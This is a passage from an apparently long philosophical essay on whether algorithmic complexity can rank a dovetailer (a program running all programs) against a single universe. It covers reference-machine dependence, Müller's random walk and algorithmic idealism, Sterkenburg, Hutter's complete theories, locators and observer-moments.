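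Müller proves that no such shares exist. He constructs an endless sequence of universal machines in which each machine M_i reads i bits and becomes an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros. Otherwise it becomes M_{i+1}. The chance of continuing is 1/2 at M_1, 3/4 at M_2, 7/8 at M_3 and so on. Multiplying these chances gives a walk that reaches M_1 about a 29 per cent chance of following the sequence forever. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, this reduces the long-run share of every machine to zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

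Müller can restore the shares by restricting the set of machines. For example, he fixes a string u and admits only machines that switch to a chosen home machine whenever u occurs in their input. If u has four bits, the walk spends at least a sixteenth of its time at the home machine. But someone then has to choose u and the home machine. Müller's general bounds on the shares are also weak. If a restricted set contained both U_nice and U_bad, the bounds would allow U_bad up to twice the share of U_nice, although U_bad is much harder to imitate.

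Müller's other objection applies beyond this walk. If we use a computable, one-to-one rule to rename every string that every machine prints, then any translation string that let machine A imitate machine B also lets the renamed A imitate the renamed B. So facts about which machines imitate which, or how easily, cannot distinguish the original machines from the renamed ones. In Müller's example, we can describe a box of gas by recording the particles' positions first and then their velocities, or the other way round, and the two records are different strings with different complexities.

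Suppose the rule swaps the first trillion bits of the dovetailer's record with the first trillion bits of our universe's history and leaves all other strings alone. On U, the dovetailer takes about 500 bits and our universe about 1,500, and on the renamed machine these lengths are swapped. Yet the renamed machine has the same place in the network of renamed machines as U has in the network of ordinary ones. If we rename all the languages in the defender's cluster, we get a second cluster whose members are just as close to one another, and in which our universe is simpler than the dovetailer. So the closeness of its members can't be what makes the ordinary cluster the right one.

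Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Leike calls the approach "remarkable but unsuccessful". The theorems rule out only methods based on how machines emulate each other. To rule out all methods, Müller has to assume that no way of naming objects with strings is better than any other. This is plausible for the two records of the gas, but a rule that swaps two particular trillion-bit strings looks as contrived as "grue", and someone who thinks some languages really are better than others will reject the assumption.

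### Counting what small machines print

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil proposed using a whole class of machines instead of a single reference machine. As Bauwens and colleagues describe the method, we run every machine of some simple kind and use a string's frequency among the outputs as its probability. The string's complexity is the negative base-2 logarithm of that frequency, so a string that an eighth of the machines print has a complexity of three bits. Because the result depends on all the machines, a designer can't change it much by building a favorite string into one of them.

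*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) applies this to Turing machines with two symbols and n states. The rule table has one instruction for each combination of state and symbol, or 2n in total. Each instruction writes a symbol and then either halts, which gives 2 options, or moves left or right and enters one of n states, which gives 4n. There are therefore (4n + 2)^(2n) machines.

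| States | Number of machines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 7,529,536 |
| 4 | 11,019,960,576 |
| 5 | 26,559,922,791,424 |

We can work out the start of the count by hand for machines run on a tape of zeros. A one-state machine either halts at once or repeats its first move forever. Twelve of the 36 halt, six printing 0 and six printing 1. Among the two-state machines, 1,000 halt at once after printing 0 and 1,000 after printing 1. Another 800 halt at the second step, 200 for each of the four two-bit strings. Shorter strings therefore start with an advantage that nobody deliberately built in.

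With more states, it is hard to know when to stop waiting for a machine to halt. The longest run of any halting machine with n states is called the Busy Beaver value for n, and these values were known only for up to four states. The 2012 paper uses theory and experiment to propose a cut-off for larger machines. According to the paper, the estimates should become finer and more stable as the number of machines grows.

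This method can't yet measure anything as complex as a dovetailer. Choosing one of the five-state machines takes about 45 bits, and we estimate that a dovetailer takes at least 400. A rule table with room for 400 bits needs about 30 states, and there are about 10^125 machines of that size. A dovetailer also never halts, so we would have to look for a finite beginning of its record.

The ranking still depends on someone's choice of the number of symbols and states, the blank tape, and equal weights for all rule tables. If a different class of simple machines gave a similar ranking of the simplest short strings, that would be some evidence that these choices matter little. But it would have the same weakness as the cluster of languages, because renaming the outputs of both classes by the same rule would change both rankings and leave them matching just as well.

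### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis faced a similar difficulty with laws of nature. In his account, the laws are the regularities in the true theory that best combines simplicity with informativeness. Without a restriction on the language, one can make any theory simple, however complicated it was, by introducing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The single axiom "everything is F" is then as simple as an axiom can be, and it excludes every world that the original theory excludes. The predicate F is like the contrived machine's single bit 1, which stands for an entire universe.

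Lewis replied that some properties are natural and others aren't, and that we should compare theories only when their basic terms refer to natural properties. Mass and charge are plausible examples, while F and "grue" aren't natural. For Lewis, this distinction is objective and doesn't depend on our habits. It would block the renaming argument, because a rule that exchanges our universe with a dovetailer's record would replace a natural way of describing the world with an unnatural one.

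The drawback is that we must accept the distinction without a definition, and we could be wrong about which properties are natural. It also isn't clear how much the distinction would help with the dovetailer. We could use a list of natural properties, such as mass and charge, to decide how to describe things in our universe. But to compare our universe with a program that runs all universes, we also need to know whether "carry out the next step of program p" is a natural operation, which we can't determine from such a list.

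Billy Wheeler takes the opposite approach, arguing that if we understand simplicity as compression, algorithmic information theory lets us compare systems of laws without appealing to natural properties. This deals with F on an ordinary machine, because "everything is F" compresses no data until the machine has a definition of F, and a program that supplies one must contain the original theory. But on a machine with F built in, the cheat works again. So although Wheeler uses algorithmic information theory to avoid choosing a language, we still need something like Lewis's natural properties to choose a machine.

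## The view that the machine belongs to the reasoner or the observer

Lewis's natural properties, if they exist, would help make one machine right for everyone. Several writers have stopped looking for such a machine. Some treat the reference machine as a record of what a person already knows or cares about, and others treat it as part of how an observer interprets the world.

### The machine as background knowledge

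Solomonoff, who invented the universal prior, recalls in *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) that he long considered its dependence on a reference machine a serious flaw and tried to find an objective machine. When he thought he had succeeded, he realized that he had no use for it. He argues that prediction always requires some information from before the data arrived, and that we put this information in by choosing the machine. If everyone had to use the same machine for every problem, someone who knew something about the source of the data couldn't use that knowledge.

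Solomonoff compares two physicians. One relies on training, reading and personal experience with patients, while the other tries to be objective and uses only what medical schools universally accept. Solomonoff would rather defend the second physician's decisions in court if he were a lawyer, but as a patient he would rather see the first.

We can put knowledge into a machine by adding definitions to its language. Once a language has a short command for a concept, every theory that uses the concept has a shorter program. Solomonoff claims that suitable changes to a language can express any prior probabilities. For example, to give a hypothesis a one in a thousand chance, we can use a machine on which its program is about ten bits long. On this view, the gruesome machine G, which favors a switch to ones after ten zeros, would be a good choice for someone who had heard from a reliable source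 that the device producing the data makes exactly this switch.

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff also describes how the machine should change with experience. Suppose a reasoner has a hundred problems to solve and starts with machine M. After the first problem, the reasoner replaces M with a machine M′ that treats the second problem exactly as M would have treated the first two together. M′ then contains everything learned from the first problem. After the second problem, the reasoner replaces M′ with M″ in the same way, and so on. Finding an exact M′ takes a very long time, so Solomonoff proposes approximating it. He compares the process to the growth of a child, who is born prepared to breathe air and learn a language, and who takes more for granted with age.

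Solomonoff originally had a different aim. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) recounts that he modeled his theory on the early work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that logical analysis alone determined how strongly evidence supports a prediction. By 1952, Carnap himself had moved to a range of rules that differ in the value of a number λ. With two possible outcomes, if k of the first n observations were zeros, his rule gives a probability of (k + λ/2)/(n + λ) that the next is a zero. After ten straight zeros, this is 92 per cent for λ = 2 but only 55 per cent for λ = 100. The prediction therefore depends on λ, which someone has to choose, as they do the reference machine.

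If Solomonoff is right, the dovetailer's length on a machine only reflects how plausible somebody already found the dovetailer. Wyeth could design a machine with a third of its inputs reserved for dovetailed universes, but he couldn't cite it as a reason for his credence of about 33 per cent. Dai has the same problem if he counts bits on an ordinary machine, so each may use his own machine but can't use it to persuade the other.

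Solomonoff's account works well for machines that have learned something, but it doesn't explain where the first machine comes from. M″ contains experience because it descends from M, but M contains none. For a child, natural selection provided the starting point by favoring good guesses about food and predators. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on whether they were inclined to believe in a dovetailed universe, so any such inclination we inherited isn't evidence about whether the universe is dovetailed. Solomonoff acknowledges that the choice of machine can change results considerably when data are scarce, and hardly any data bear on this question.

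A reference machine can also encode an assumption, which looks the same in the machine as knowledge would. For example, someone could give our universe a one-bit program without having learned anything relevant. Solomonoff suggests that people who value objectivity could agree on a default machine, but they would then need a way to choose it.

### The universal prior without simplicity

Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, argues that simplicity doesn't explain why the universal prior works. He relies on the theorem, which he credits to Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, that the universal priors are exactly the weighted averages of semicomputable hypotheses described earlier. We can define those averages without mentioning programs or their lengths, so we should be able to explain any virtue that all these priors share without appealing to a preference for short programs.

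Sterkenburg applies the theorem to an argument for Occam's razor that he finds suggested in many writings on the subject, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi:

1. Universal priors favor simple continuations of the data, meaning those that make the whole sequence more compressible.
2. Universal priors are reliable in essentially every case, because their forecasts converge to the true probabilities.
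3. Therefore, predictors that favor simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

The convergence in the second premise requires that some semicomputable hypothesis gives the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that convergence then happens with probability 1, and Sterkenburg uses this theorem to restate both premises. The first becomes the claim that these predictors assume the data have a semicomputable source, and the second becomes the claim that they are reliable if the data do have one. He concludes that "we got out what we put in, after all," because together the premises show only that people who make an assumption will do well if it is true.

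The mistake in the argument is attributing the reliability to simplicity. Any Bayesian who averages over a countable list of hypotheses has the same guarantee if the true hypothesis is on the list. The earlier limit of log2(1/w) bits for a hypothesis of weight w holds whether or not w is related to program length.

The guarantee depends very little on simplicity. A prior could give half its weight to a hypothesis whose shortest program on U takes a million bits, and only 2^(−1000) to the hypothesis that all bits are zeros. If the other weights are suitable, this prior is M_V for some universal machine V. It is as reliable in the long run as M_U, although users of U would say that it favors complexity. It can't favor complex hypotheses throughout, however, because when infinitely many positive weights add up to at most 1, only finitely many can exceed any given positive weight. This weak form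 of Occam's razor holds for any list of hypotheses in any order, but it doesn't tell us which of two particular hypotheses deserves more weight.

Bruno de Finetti proved an earlier theorem of this kind in the 1930s. It shows that forecasters who pay attention only to the number of zeros and ones, and not to their order, are exactly those who average over coins with different fixed biases. De Finetti concluded that we can stop talking about unknown biases and discuss only our forecasts. Sterkenburg instead uses such theorems to identify what a forecaster is assuming.

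In a later paper, *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, Sterkenburg shows that even the fair coin is unnecessary. Suppose the coin that supplies a machine's input lands on 1 three quarters of the time. A program of ten ones then has a probability of about 5.6 per cent and a program of ten zeros about one in a million, a ratio of 59,049 between two programs of the same length. Yet the class of priors we get from all universal machines with this coin is exactly the same as before. The same is true of any computable random source that gives each individual infinite sequence a probability of zero, as long as we use universal machines suited to that source. This is roughly because a machine can first convert one kind of randomness into the other. A particular machine may produce a different prior when we change the coin, but some other machine with a fair coin produces that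 prior too. The formula 2^(−|p|), which turns a 1,000-bit difference in length into odds of 2^1000 to one, is therefore a convention that we could replace without changing the class of priors.

These results leave the dovetailer with no advantage that doesn't depend on the machine. Since we can make any finite sequence simple by choosing a suitable machine, Sterkenburg argues that this notion of simplicity is meaningful only for infinite sequences. An infinite sequence is simple in this sense if some semicomputable hypothesis fits it in the long run. The dovetailer's record passes this test. If the history of our universe is computable, it passes too, and neither is simpler than the other.

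Sterkenburg also sees little reason to assume that processes in the world must be computable. He finds it more natural to apply the restriction to the forecasting methods we can design. We must be able to at least approximate such a method's forecasts by calculation, and the universal prior eventually predicts as well as any method of this kind. This supports Wyeth's position, since it is a reason to predict with the universal prior but not to believe in a machine that runs everything.

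But a description can leave out simplicity without showing that simplicity is absent. The theorem is about the whole class of priors. Once we fix U, the prior M_U favors whatever is short on U, and someone with good reason to trust U can still use the dovetailer's length on U as an argument. Calling M_U a weighted average also leaves its weights unexplained, and we can explain them in one line by the lengths of translation strings. Sterkenburg would presumably reply that the reason to trust U must come from outside the theory. He grants that some machines appear more natural than others, but he sees no principled way to single one out.

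### A measure of concern

Long before his exchange with Wyeth, Wei Dai was puzzled that nobody could define complexity without leaving the choice of machine open, and asked whether this made complexity subjective. Someone replied that we don't call the running time of Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, subjective just because its description leaves the programming language open. But statements about Quicksort's running time usually concern how the time grows with the length of the list and ignore constant factors. The comparison between the dovetailer and our universe depends on the constants.

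Dai was torn between two ways of understanding a prior over universes. There might be an objective simplicity prior that reality follows, which we could perhaps discover. Or the prior might express how much we care about one universe compared with another. We can then suppose that all the universes exist, and each one's weight is how much it should count when we decide what to do.

For example, suppose universes A and B both exist, and the program for A is two bits longer than the program for B. We are considering an action that would give A's inhabitants three units of benefit and take one unit from B's inhabitants. The weights are 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B, so the total is 3/5 − 4/5 = −1/5, and we shouldn't do it. On another machine, the two programs might be equally long. Each weight is then 1/2, the total is 3/2 − 1/2 = +1, and a user of that machine should go ahead. If the weights are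 meant to match an objective prior, at least one of us has the wrong weights. If they express concern, we are more like two donors who support different charities. You can't tell from our decisions which kind of weight we are using, because in both cases we multiply each weight by the benefit and add the results.

If the weights express concern, the dovetailer's short program can't be evidence that a dovetailed universe exists, because on this view the universes are already assumed to exist. Wyeth expected a superintelligence to recognize that taking such a universe seriously is a mistake. On this view, that could only mean that the superintelligence would care about other things, or that we would if we thought more carefully. Dai concluded in 2025 that such universes keep a weight we have to consider in our decisions, which is compatible with either reading.

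Dai doubted that a measure based on a universal Turing machine would be the right one in either case. People use these machines because they help them reason about practical computers, which has little to do with what reality is like or what we care about.

It is hard to see why a program's length should matter morally. If one universe's program is ten bits longer than another's, its inhabitants' suffering counts about a thousandth as much, even if their lives are identical. Hardly anyone thinks people's suffering should be discounted this way. Weighting every universe equally also fails when there are infinitely many, because the totals may be infinite or undefined. Weights based on length solve this problem, but so would any other weights with a finite sum.

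We also use priors to form expectations. When we drop a glass, we expect it to break, and we would be surprised if it floated. If the prior expresses only concern, we just care more about the universes in which the glass breaks. A person could then stop fearing that they have a disease by no longer caring about the universes in which they have it. Defenders might reply that we can't change our concerns at will, but that wouldn't explain why a floating glass would surprise us. I think this is a serious problem for the view as an account of belief, though the view might still be useful for making decisions about universes we can never observe.

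### Standish's observer

Russell Standish gives the machine's role to the observer because he wants to explain why the world looks orderly. In *Why Occam's Razor*, he starts from the set of all infinite bit strings and gives equal weight to all prefixes of the same length. An observer reads a string bit by bit and settles on a meaning after a finite number of bits. Many strings can have the same meaning. The probability of a meaning is the share of strings that lead the observer to it, and its complexity is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share.

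Suppose an observer recognizes a lion in any string that starts with one of 64 particular patterns of 20 bits. Those strings make up 64/2^20 = 2^(−14) of all strings, so the lion has a complexity of 14 bits for this observer. For a stricter observer who accepts only one of the patterns, its complexity is 20 bits. If the observer is a universal machine, these complexities agree with Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. Each observer should therefore expect a world that is simple by that observer's own standard.

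Standish's view revives ALPHABET, Schmidhuber's program that prints all bit strings and doesn't favor orderly histories over noise. Standish's observer supplies the preference for order by treating a few bits as instructions for a whole world and ignoring the rest. Nothing outside the observer has to run programs, so the universe doesn't need a dovetailer. Calling the dovetailer short then means that an observer needs few bits to arrive at the idea. This standard of shortness isn't arbitrary for any particular observer, since each observer has only one way of interpreting things.

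But human observers are part of the world. If the observer stands outside all the strings, Standish hasn't explained where the observer comes from. If a string has to contain the observer, we need to know which strings are probable before we know which observers there are, but only an observer can give the strings their probabilities.

It is also unclear why different observers agree. A human brain has about 10^14 connections, so a string that makes one brain imitate another might be trillions of bits long. The invariance theorem would then allow two neighbors to assign very different probabilities to the same worlds. But they seem to live in the same world and find roughly the same things simple. Their shared evolution might explain this, but that is part of the world whose orderliness Standish set out to explain.

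### Müller's self states

Markus Müller, whose random walk failed to produce natural weights for machines, also begins with observers, but he doesn't identify them with a machine. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller 2026) describes an observer at a given moment as a "self state", an abstract pattern of information that might include memories and current perceptions. If several brains contain the same pattern, you are the pattern and not any one of the brains. The theory's central postulate is that each possible next self state has the chance that a universal method of induction would assign to it. Müller thus takes a method we normally use to decide what to believe and makes it a law about what actually happens to an observer.

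In the simplest version, called the bit model, a self state is a finite bit string x that grows by one bit at a time. The chance that the next bit is b is M_U(xb)/M_U(x), adjusted so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Müller considers the priors of all universal machines U and counts a prediction as part of the theory only if it is the same for every U.

The theory doesn't assume an external world, so it has to explain why we seem to live in one. Müller uses a result he calls inverse Solomonoff induction. Let μ be any computable rule that gives probabilities for the next bit, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's chances for the next bit converge to those given by μ. From then on, things happen to the observer almost exactly as if the observer were part of a computation that follows μ, and this computation plays the role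 of the external world. The process has to be simple, but the observer's experiences can be complex, just as tossing a coin many times is a simple process with complex results.

Müller treats these computations as convenient fictions that no actual machine has to carry out. A program for our universe alone and a dovetailer that also runs our universe can therefore be two descriptions of the same μ. If they give an observer the same probabilities, the theory contains no further fact about which of them is real, so the dispute about which program is shorter has no consequences for what exists.

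Müller avoids choosing a machine, but few predictions hold for every machine. On any universal machine, each computable μ has some chance of describing the observer's future, but the size of that chance depends on the machine, because K(μ) may be one bit on one machine and a million bits on another. So we can't use the claim that simpler worlds are more probable to tell which of two particular worlds is more probable.

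The same problem affects the next moment. For any self state x, we can build a universal machine that prints x followed by endless ones, unless its input begins with twenty zeros, in which case it runs the rest of the input on U. On this machine, the probability that a 1 comes after x is more than 99.9999 per cent. If we build in zeros instead, a 0 becomes just as probable. If we require all machines to agree, we can conclude only that neither bit is impossible. For any single moment, Müller's criterion therefore gives almost no answer to the question in his subtitle, which is what you should believe you will experience next.

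Müller says that researchers in this field mostly study how such quantities grow, and that this removes most worries about the choice of machine. A human self state also contains a lot of data, which should outweigh a difference of a few hundred bits between machines. But we can build the machine just described for any x, however long. Müller could exclude it by admitting only machines close to a trusted one, but Leike's objection to that proposal would apply too.

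Müller has proved these results only for the bit model, in which observers never forget anything. He calls this unrealistic and is working on a version in which the self state can lose information.

### Wolfram's ruliad

Müller keeps only the predictions on which all machines agree. The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a bolder claim, that the collection of all computations is the same whichever machine we start from. In 2021 he named the result of following all possible computational rules in all possible ways the "ruliad". We could generate it with Turing machines or with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Wolfram argues that any universal system would give us the same ruliad, because these systems can imitate one another, and that choosing a system is like choosing coordinates for a map. In his view, observers occupy different positions within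 the ruliad, and we find the laws of physics that we do because we have limited computing power and think of ourselves as persisting through time.

Wolfram holds that the ruliad, the universe of all computations, exists necessarily, just as 2 + 2 necessarily equals 4. If he is right, we don't need to weigh it against a single universe. Whether it is simple is then irrelevant to whether it exists, and so is the charge that calling it simple is circular.

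The nesting of dovetailers supports Wolfram's claim about what the collection contains, but we saw that switching machines can still change the odds between two histories enormously. Similarly, two lists can both eventually contain every whole number and still differ in what fraction of their entries are even. The fraction is half if we alternate between odd and even numbers, and nine tenths if we write nine even numbers after each odd one.

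To predict what we should see, Wolfram therefore needs more than the contents of the ruliad. He appeals to the characteristics of observers like us, but presumably some such observers see stable laws and others see those laws break down tomorrow. Which kind is more common depends on how we count them, and the argument that all machines generate the same ruliad doesn't provide a way to count.

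## Whether finding ourselves inside the dovetailer cancels its simplicity

A dovetailer prints every computable history, including histories that match ours so far and then become chaotic tomorrow. To predict anything from its output, we have to add a locator, the information that picks out our own data. If the locator's bits count toward the dovetailer's complexity, the dovetailer goes from being simpler than a single universe to being more complex.

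### What it costs to pick out one program

Let p be the shortest program for our universe on the reference machine U. We can run p directly, which takes |p| bits. Or we can run the dovetailer, which takes d bits, and add a routine of r bits that reads the record and keeps only what one program printed. The routine has to know which program to keep. Since the dovetailer runs all programs, the general way to name one is to give the program itself, which takes |p| bits. The second method therefore takes

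d + r + |p| bits.

The detour adds d + r bits, however long p is. In our running illustration, the dovetailer takes 500 bits and our universe takes 1,500. Without a locator, the odds were 2^1000 to one in favor of the dovetailer. The locator brings the dovetailer's total to at least 2,000 bits, so the odds are at least 2^500 to one against it. If p had a million bits, the dovetailer alone would be 999,500 bits shorter than p, but with its locator it would still be at least 500 bits longer.

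The dovetailer and any locator together form a program for our data x, so by definition their combined length is at least K_U(x). This holds on every reference machine, even one on which a single bit runs the dovetailer.

A program that uses a dovetailer can at best match the length of the shortest program for our data, and it does so only if the shortest program also uses one. Suppose that when a machine's input starts with a 1, it dovetails all programs for U but prints only the output of the program that follows the 1. When its input starts with 1,000 zeros, it directly runs the program that follows them. The shortest program for any history then uses the dovetailing mode, even though this machine makes exactly the same predictions as U.

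Wyeth drew a similar conclusion in his exchange with Dai. He thought that the elegance of a mathematical multiverse gives us no reason to prefer it, because the extra information needed to specify where we are cancels the gain in simplicity almost exactly. He made an exception for people who like elegant theories whether or not they predict more. On the count above, using the dovetailer makes the total description slightly longer, by the length of the dovetailer itself.

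Dai claimed that observations can't lower the weight of a dovetailed universe. If we again treat such a universe as the hypothesis that our data come from a universal machine with random input, each observation reduces its weight by the same factor as the total weight of all hypotheses. So Dai is right that observations can't lower the universe's share of the total, but they can't raise it either, and on U the share remains about 2^(−500).

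Dai was speaking of many such hypotheses together, but 500-bit variants would make up one per cent of our credence on U only if there were about 2^493 of them, or one in every hundred strings of that length. On a machine that reserves half its inputs for dovetailed universes, their share starts at one half and also stays there. So our credence in the dovetailer still depends on the choice of machine, even though that choice can't make the dovetailer a better predictor.

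### Flying rabbits

The idea of counting the locator's length came from Dai himself, on the mailing list he ran in the 1990s. The contributor who signed himself Hal was the programmer Hal Finney. His worry about the dovetailer concerned one explanation of why the world is orderly, which is that universes with shorter programs are more probable. On this view, a universe where rabbits occasionally fly needs extra bits to describe the exceptions to its laws, so we should expect not to live in one.

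Finney called the dovetailer a hole in this explanation. By the same reasoning, we probably live in the dovetailer's output, which includes flying rabbits, so the shortness of our laws no longer explains why we don't see any.

Maloney, who saw no hole, said he would reject any theory that needed ad hoc reasons for leaving some universes out. He proposed predicting what we will see next by considering every observer who sees what we see now and adding up the probabilities of what they see next. But he worried that these probabilities depended on the choice of machine, and thought someone should be able to show that they didn't.

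Finney considered two repairs. The first would disqualify programs that create more than one universe, but it requires an objective definition of "one universe", perhaps as a single connected spacetime, and he thought this complicated the theory too much. He preferred Dai's repair, in which a structure's weight depends on the combined length of two programs, one that creates its universe and one that finds the structure there. Finding a flying-rabbit universe in the dovetailer's output takes a program at least as long as one that creates such a universe directly, so the dovetailer doesn't make flying rabbits more probable.

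Schmidhuber replied that nobody needed a new rule. In the standard theory, the complexity of a universe is the length of the shortest program that computes only that universe. He compared the dovetailer to a program for the digits of pi, which he took to contain the beginning of every universe. (Mathematicians suspect that pi contains every finite string, but nobody has proved it.) Picking one universe out of those digits takes extra information that we can't neglect. He added that a theory of "everything" isn't enough for prediction, because Bayes' rule requires prior probabilities for particular universes.

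This reply is in tension with Schmidhuber's 1997 argument that computing all universes takes less information than computing one. He leaves out the locator when he compares the dovetailer with our universe, but includes it when he predicts what will happen next. These choices are consistent only if the comparison is about the information needed to produce a universe and doesn't affect what we should expect to see.

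James Higgo, another contributor, thought that our universe becomes irregular in most of its branches, but that we don't experience those branches because we die in them. This might explain why we never see the air turn to fire, but it doesn't explain why we never see flying rabbits, since seeing one wouldn't kill us.

### Hutter's complete theories

Marcus Hutter made the accounting precise. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of everything is incomplete until it includes the observer. His complete theories consist of a program q that generates a universe and a program s that extracts one observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, he chooses the one with the smallest total

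Length(q) + Length(s).

The program s covers both where the observer is and what the observer can perceive. For someone in a universe like ours, the location takes surprisingly few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed in the visible universe. If we number them by date of birth, the Sun's number takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. (Specifying the current second in the 14 billion years since the big bang would add about 59.)

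By these figures, scientists were right to accept ever larger universes. When astronomers put the Sun at the center of their model, they added 3 bits to say which planet we are on but saved many more by simplifying the planets' motions. Making a universe a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to an address in it.

The address of a program inside the dovetailer, however, is as long as the program. Hutter guesses that a program simulating the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits, which is ten times the length we have been assuming. In the table, we use both figures, keep our 500 bits for the dovetailer, and leave out the routine that reads its record.

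| Hypothesis | Program that generates everything | Finding our universe | Finding one person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our universe alone, 1,500 bits | 1,500 | 0 | 111 | 1,611 |
| Dovetailer | 500 | 1,500 | 111 | 2,111 |
| Our universe alone, 16,000 bits | 16,000 | 0 | 111 | 16,111 |
| Dovetailer | 500 | 16,000 | 111 | 16,611 |

Hutter therefore finds that adding the dovetailer to whatever theory physicists settle on makes that theory slightly worse, always by a constant number of bits. He calls the dovetailer on its own "a theory of nothing".

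The 10^100-bit advantage that true noise might have given the dovetailer disappears because the locator must specify the one program that prints our history, and that program contains all the noise. A single universe governed by chance has the same penalty in the form of a low probability, because its laws give any particular sequence of n random bits a probability of 2^(−n).

Finney ran into this problem with Everett's many worlds. He estimated that finding a brain-sized region in the visible universe takes about 300 bits, and that a complete program for extracting one moment of someone's experience might take fewer than 1,000. He then noticed that he had ignored the branches, and roughly estimated that specifying one might take 2^100 bits, far more than writing out the experience itself. He hoped that some structure among the branches would make the search easier. The comparison with chance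 suggests that the problem is smaller than he feared, because an observer's data depend on only some of the random outcomes, and a theory with a single random history has to account for those outcomes too.

### Locating by position

So far the locator has specified a program. It could instead specify a position in the dovetailer's run, such as "step number N".

As we saw, the weighted schedule first reaches step t of program p around phase |p| + log2 t, and the phases up to phase k take about 2^k steps in all. The position of that step is therefore

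N ≈ t · 2^|p| and log2 N ≈ |p| + log2 t.

Writing down N takes log2 N bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. If we weight positions by the length of their numbers, step t of program p gets a weight of roughly 2^(−|p|)/t. The locator is only a number and doesn't explicitly favor short programs, but they still get more weight because the schedule reaches them sooner. This is the earlier measure, which counts length and time once each, so it also penalizes time.

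Other schedules give other weights. The table compares the weighted schedule with the plain one, which adds one program in each phase, and with Schmidhuber's 1997 schedule, which gives program number k one step in 2^k. For each schedule, it shows how many bits are needed to write the position of the 1,024th step of a ten-bit program and of step 10^120 of a 1,500-bit program, which stands in for our universe.

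| Schedule | Approximate position of step t of p | Ten-bit program | 1,500-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | t · 2^\|p\| | 20 | 1,900 |
| Plain | (2^\|p\| + t)² / 2 | 21 | 3,000 |
| 1997 | t · 2^(2^\|p\|) | 1,034 | 2^1500 |

On the plain schedule, each extra bit of program adds two bits to the address, and the time t adds almost nothing until it approaches 2^|p|. On the 1997 schedule, each extra bit of program doubles the length of the address. All three dovetailers run the same programs, and their own code probably differs by no more than a few hundred bits.

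Even if we agree on a schedule, the weights depend on what we count. The weighted schedule restarts every program in each phase, so once step t of p has occurred, it occurs once in every later phase. If we weight steps by how often they occur instead of how soon, the preference for short programs disappears, because every step of every program occurs equally often in the long run. If we weight programs by computing time, the preference returns, because the dovetailer runs short programs further in each phase.

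Bruno Marchal, who also wrote to the mailing list, argued that it shouldn't matter how soon the dovetailer reaches us. If a machine scans you, destroys you and builds copies of you in two places, one of them a year late, the late copy notices no delay. So Marchal thinks the delay shouldn't change your expectation of finding yourself in one place or the other. The dovetailer runs forever and recreates your present state of mind infinitely many times, and in his view all of those occasions count, whenever they happen. This is a good reason to reject the penalty on time. But it leaves us comparing infinite collections of copies, and the proportions in such collections depend on how we order them, just as the proportion of even numbers in an infinite list of all the whole numbers depends on the order of the list.

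Finney had already conceded the general point in January 1999. He thought that penalties for program size, running time and size of output were all somewhat plausible, and saw no unique way to measure how much a program contributes to reality.

A schedule can do anything that a choice of reference machine can do. A designer might write a dovetailer that gives every second step to the program for our universe, which puts step t of our history at position 2t. The address then takes only log2 t + 1 bits. Or the designer might divide the steps according to program lengths on some machine V, so that a dovetailer running on U would favor programs that are short on V. We can discourage such tricks by counting the bits of the dovetailer's text, since the first dovetailer has to contain the program for our universe. But we would be measuring that text on U, so we would still need a reason to choose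 U as the reference machine.

We might try to avoid depending on the schedule by describing the position with a short program instead of writing out its digits. Given p and t, a small routine can calculate N on any simple schedule, so the choice among simple schedules makes little difference. But this makes the dovetailer almost irrelevant. Hutter considers a universe that contains the binary numbers written one after another, much like ALPHABET. Finding our history there means giving its number, which is the history itself, so he concludes that the locator is enormous. Yet his formula accepts any program as a locator, including one that does not use the list of numbers and computes our history from the laws of physics. With that locator, the list of all numbers, like the dovetailer, is only a constant number of bits worse than an ordinary theory, and its constant may be smaller than the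 dovetailer's.

So defenders have to choose what counts as a locator. If locators are plain positions, the dovetailer does favor orderly worlds, but how strongly depends on the schedule. If locators can be programs, the schedule hardly matters, but the dovetailer has no advantage over a list of everything.

### Observer-moments

Another approach assigns probabilities to "observer-instants", single moments of someone's experience, instead of finding the right universe first and then the observer. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, compared several ways of doing this. One gives every observer-instant the full prior weight of its world, and another divides that weight equally among the world's observer-instants.

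Suppose world A has a prior weight of 3/4 and one observer-instant, and world B has a prior weight of 1/4 and nine observer-instants. We should be 75 per cent confident of being in B if each observer-instant gets its world's full weight, but only 25 per cent confident if the observer-instants in a world split its weight equally. Dai discarded the first method because simple worlds that merely count, and so contain vast numbers of observer-instants, would dominate it. Both methods fail for a world with infinitely many observer-instants, such as a dovetailer.

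Dai's remaining proposal was to encode the observer-instant as a string and give it a weight proportional to its universal prior. This became known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". *Summary of UDASSA*, also by Finney, defines an observer-moment as a stretch of experience so short that nothing perceptibly changes in it. Under the self-selection assumption, you should think of your present moment as a random draw from all such moments, with probabilities given by the universal prior. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, suspected that most of the weight of moments like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. Paul Christiano later arrived at the same idea independently. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, he proposed applying a complexity prior directly to experiences, instead of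 using it to choose a universe and then counting the observers there.

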